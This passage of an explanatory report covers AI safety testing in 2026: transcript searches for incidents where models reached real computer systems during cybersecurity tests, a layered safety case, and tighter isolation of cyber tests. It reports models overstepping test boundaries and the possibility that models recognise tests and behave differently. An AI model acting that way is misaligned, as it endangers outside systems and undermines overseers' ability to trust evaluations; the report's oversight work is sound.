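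Searches of past records can also miss incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. It later discovered that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases again served as a small positive control. It strengthens the evidence that there were no others, at least none resembling those four.

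In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also now bases its case for safety on a combination of claims about the models' hidden abilities, known faults, training and safeguards, rather than on a single score. Combining claims helps if they rest on separate evidence, so that one can hold when another fails. But several of them depend at least partly on how models behave in tests, and the report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

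Since the July incident, AISI has improved how it isolates and monitors models during dangerous tests, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Removing access protects outsiders, but it may also make a test easier for a model to recognise and take away tools that a real attacker would have. Testers then need more realistic simulations to compensate.

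Public testers also depend on developers to give them models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.
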